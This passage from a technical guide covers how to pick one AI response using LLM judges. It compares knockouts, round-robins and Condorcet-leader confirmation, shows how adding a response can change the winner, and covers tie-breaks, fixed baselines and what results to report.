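Of the rules in the table, averaging a listwise judge over eight orders gives the best results for the resources it uses. But the other responses still influence the judge. Shuffling the images changed its pick in 25% of groups, and swapping one losing image for another also changed its pick more often than chance would explain.

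In results on text, making many more comparisons has helped less. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, a judge with 7 billion parameters chose among eight solutions to each mathematics problem. A knockout picked a correct solution 88.2% of the time, and Elo ratings from a round-robin did so 88.5% of the time. With a 32-billion-parameter judge, the figures were 90.0% and 90.3%. Deciding each knockout match by a majority of eight judge calls raised the knockout's accuracy to 88.7% with the smaller judge and 90.4% with the larger, slightly above the round-robin with one call per match.

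In Landesberg's test with four responses per prompt, comparing every pair worked clearly worse than scoring each response separately. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, separate scores recovered 26.2% of the possible gain, while comparing all six pairs recovered 12.3% and used 2.4 times as many tokens. Both methods did much better with GPT-5 on 40 prompts, but separate scores still led by 79.8% to 68.6%. Using only four of the six comparisons gave slightly better picks than using all six, so the other two apparently added more error than information. *BracketRank* (2026) reports a similar result for search, where a knockout between groups of documents produced a better ranking than a round-robin.

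The image results therefore don't justify a full table of comparisons in every case. A developer can first try methods that use fewer comparisons on about a hundred prompts where the best response is known, and add more only if they improve the picks.

### Confirming a leader

A rule that always picks the Condorcet winner can skip the remaining comparisons once the judge has found one. Chang and colleagues' shortcut has five steps:

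1. Propose a leader, for example the pick from one listwise call.
2. Compare it with each of the other N − 1 responses in both orders, which takes 2(N − 1) calls.
3. If it wins every comparison, return it.
4. If it loses any, move to the response that beat it by the most and hasn't yet led. Repeat from step 2, reusing the comparisons already made.
5. If no such response is left, complete the table and apply the full rule.

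With eight responses, confirming the first leader takes 14 calls. A second leader has already been compared with the first, so it needs 12 more, and a third needs another 10. The listwise pick was the Condorcet winner in 43% of the 256 groups. The procedure needed all 56 calls only in the few groups with no Condorcet winner. The average was about 24 calls, including the listwise call used to pick the first leader.

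The first guess hardly affects the number of calls. Starting with whichever image came first took 28.7 calls on average, even though that image was the right one only 10.5% of the time. Chang and colleagues project that the shortcut would cut judging time per group from 4.9 seconds to 2.3, compared with 0.2 for a single listwise call.

A knockout can also identify the leader, since a Condorcet winner always wins it. With eight responses, the knockout takes seven matches, and its winner has already beaten three rivals. Comparing it with the other four brings the total to 11 matches, or 22 calls if each pair is judged in both orders. If the winner loses any of the four extra matches, there is no Condorcet winner.

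A knockout with confirmation saves more calls as the number of responses grows. For 32 responses, with each comparison run in both orders, the full table takes 992 calls and the knockout with confirmation takes 114.

Other formats fall between a knockout and a full table. Each round of a Swiss tournament pairs responses with equal records and eliminates none. *ArenaRL* (2026) uses about log₂ N rounds, which makes 12 matches for eight responses. *WATERFALL* (2026) compared trained agents rather than responses, at a cost of $8.48 for a Swiss tournament and $15.40 for a round-robin, and both formats found the same top three at one stage of training. *ArenaRL* also tried giving each candidate a second chance after a loss, but a single-elimination bracket with good seeding ranked the candidates better with about the same number of comparisons. These formats suit a developer who needs a ranking.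 For a single pick, the confirmation step has the advantage of showing whether a Condorcet winner exists.

The shortcut doesn't work for rules that add up margins, which may reject a Condorcet winner. It also doesn't help when the comparisons serve as training rewards, because every response must then be compared with all the others.

### When a changed winner does no harm

On tasks where responses are clearly either acceptable or unacceptable, such as mathematical proofs, a spoiler does little harm if it only replaces one valid response with another.

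In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study how to pick an acceptable response without starting from a reliable reward model. Their method uses examples labelled acceptable or unacceptable to train a judge that compares two responses. The judge then compares every pair of new responses, and the method returns the one with the most wins, choosing at random if several tie. They prove that the method returns an acceptable response if at least one of the new responses is acceptable and the judge is right about every pair with one acceptable and one unacceptable response.

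We can prove this by counting wins. Suppose there are B unacceptable responses and at least one acceptable response. Each acceptable response beats all the unacceptable ones, so it has at least B wins. An unacceptable response can beat only other unacceptable ones, so it has at most B − 1 wins. Therefore, no unacceptable response can have the most wins.

If every acceptable response beats every unacceptable one, the response with the most wins will be acceptable, whatever the judge's verdicts within each group. With three acceptable responses and five unacceptable ones, the acceptable three may form a cycle, and a newly added response may change which of them wins. But each of the three has at least five wins, and no unacceptable response has more than four.

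A knockout gives the same guarantee with seven matches instead of 28, since only another acceptable response can eliminate an acceptable one. The extra matches make counting wins more robust to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly prefers one unacceptable response to one acceptable response, the unacceptable response has at most B wins, where B is the number of unacceptable responses. If there are at least three acceptable responses, two of them are unaffected by the mistake, and whichever beats the other has at least B + 1 wins. In a knockout, the same mistake in the final would select the unacceptable response.

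Adding up margins can fail even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose only A is acceptable, and it beats B and C by 1 each, while B beats C by 10. A's total is 2 and B's is 9, so the rule returns B.

To guarantee an acceptable response 95% of the time with eight responses, Hanneke and colleagues require less than a 0.1% chance that a random pair contains one acceptable and one unacceptable response and the judge picks the wrong one. Their bound assumes the worst-case distribution of errors, so a less accurate judge may do well enough in practice. The sample must also contain an acceptable response. By their formula, eight responses are enough for the 95% guarantee if the model writes an acceptable one half the time, but it needs 37 if it writes one only a tenth of the time.

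Open-ended tasks rarely have such a clear line. Suppose a tenant asks what to do about a broken heating system. Response A recommends a formal letter to the landlord, and B recommends withholding rent. Both are well written, and the judge only slightly prefers one. If a spoiler changes the winner from A to B, the tenant may risk eviction because of a third response they never see. The same kind of switch could change the position the system appears to take on a political question, or turn an apology into a refusal in a reply to a complaint.

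People can see a clear difference between two candidates even when the judge's choice between them is close. On the images that people had rated, Chang and colleagues looked at cases where shuffling the list changed the listwise judge's pick. The two picks differed by 0.48 points on average on a five-point scale, which is a large gap given that the best image for a prompt beats a random one by 0.62.

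A developer can make switches safer by setting requirements for every response and removing those that fail before the comparisons start. The tenant's system might reject any response that recommends a legally risky step without mentioning the risks. If the screening is accurate, a spoiler can then only change the winner from one response that meets the requirements to another. To see whether the remaining switches matter, people can compare the old and new winners on the prompts that the leave-one-out check flagged.

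### When no response beats all the others

Fields without a Condorcet winner are usually rare enough that a developer can handle them separately, in one of several ways. In all 20 such fields in Chang and colleagues' two sets, exactly three images tied for the most wins after the cover step.

The system can return all the tied responses. A user can easily look through three drafts of an email, but returning several responses doesn't work for an agent that has to take one action.

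It can also ask a person. At the rates in those two sets, 1,000 prompts would produce about 43 to 70 such questions. That is affordable for legal or medical advice, but probably not for a chatbot with millions of users. The person may also find that a mistake by the judge caused the cycle.

A random draw treats the tied responses equally and takes no extra work. In the larger set, drawing among the tied images recovered 62.4% of the possible gain, compared with 64.2% when summed margins broke the tie. Breaking ties by an arbitrary code computed from each image file recovered 61.6% in the larger set. In the smaller set it recovered 61.3%, compared with 59.3% for margins. With so few ties, these differences are weak evidence about which tie-break is best. If the margins in the cycle are very unequal, a maximal lottery can set each response's chance of being picked, in place of an equal draw.

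A preset order is the only one of these options that always returns a single response and still satisfies binary expansion consistency. A developer who orders responses by reward-model score needs those scores only for the few fields without a Condorcet winner, because the order makes no difference in the others. The drawback is that the scores then strongly influence the choice in the cases where the judge's verdicts conflict.

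For most single-response systems, a sensible default is to confirm a leader by comparing responses in both orders, and to choose by a preset ranking if no leader can be confirmed. Where a wrong choice could have serious consequences, a person should decide instead.

### Comparing with a fixed baseline

Another way to prevent spoilers is to compare each response only with the same baseline response. Each response's score is how strongly it beats the baseline. Adding a response then leaves the existing scores unchanged, as with a pointwise reward model. Comparing eight responses with the baseline in both orders takes 16 calls.

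The choice of baseline affects the ranking. Suppose A beats baseline Y by 3 and B beats it by 1, so A ranks higher. Against baseline Z, A might lose by 1 while B wins by 2, so B ranks higher. Neither result shows whether the judge would prefer A or B in a direct comparison.

Most evidence on baselines comes from rankings of whole models. Xu and colleagues found that the ranking of 20 models changed with the baseline, because the judge's preferences weren't fully consistent. When they replaced the baseline with a round-robin and Bradley–Terry ratings, rank correlation with human votes rose from 82.1% to 86.3%.

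Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried each of 22 models as the baseline on 750 prompts. They measured how well each resulting ranking correlated with the one from comparing all pairs, where 1 means the same order. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the middling Gemma 3 27B gave a correlation of 0.957, while OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, gave 0.818. Because o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, comparisons with it on those prompts couldn't separate the others.

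The same problem would arise within a single prompt if the baseline were so good that all eight responses lost to it. Counting wins would leave them tied, and only the size of the losses could separate them. A baseline of ordinary quality is a better choice, for example one response from the same model that the system sets aside before sampling the rest. The final pick then depends on that one random response, but the dependence doesn't change as more responses are added.

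A baseline that changes during sampling lacks this protection. In *Reasoning Arena* (2026), the judge compares each new response with the best, median and worst responses so far. This requires only about three comparisons per response, but a losing response can become the new median or worst and affect later scores.

With three responses or fewer, a baseline saves nothing. Three responses form only three pairs, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing them all directly.

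### What to report

Readers can interpret a spoiler rate only if they know how the system chose its winners. This invented example covers 500 prompts with eight responses each:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Selection rule, including every tie-break | Condorcet winner; otherwise the fixed-order rule |
| Order of the responses | By reward-model score, best at the bottom; scores stored |
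| Calls per pair | Two, one in each order; log-odds added |
| Fields with no Condorcet winner | 24 of 500 (4.8%) |
| Flags when removing a losing response | 0 of 3,500 removals |
| Changes of winner without a flag | 9 of 3,500 removals |
| Noise floor | Winner changed on 31 of 500 prompts (6.2%) when the same fields were judged again |

In this example, the selection rule is designed to prevent flags, so any flag would point to a programming error or a verdict that changed between calculations. The picks are still far from stable, because judging the same responses again (the noise floor) changes the winner in more fields than the number that lack a Condorcet winner. This developer would gain more from extra calls on close pairs than from another selection rule.

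If the system uses a baseline, the report should identify it and give the share of comparisons that separated the responses. It should also include the quality of the final picks, because a judge's accuracy on single pairs predicts that quality poorly. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on records of research agents' work. The judges were less accurate at picking the one sound record from a group with four to seven flawed ones than at telling a sound record from a single flawed one.
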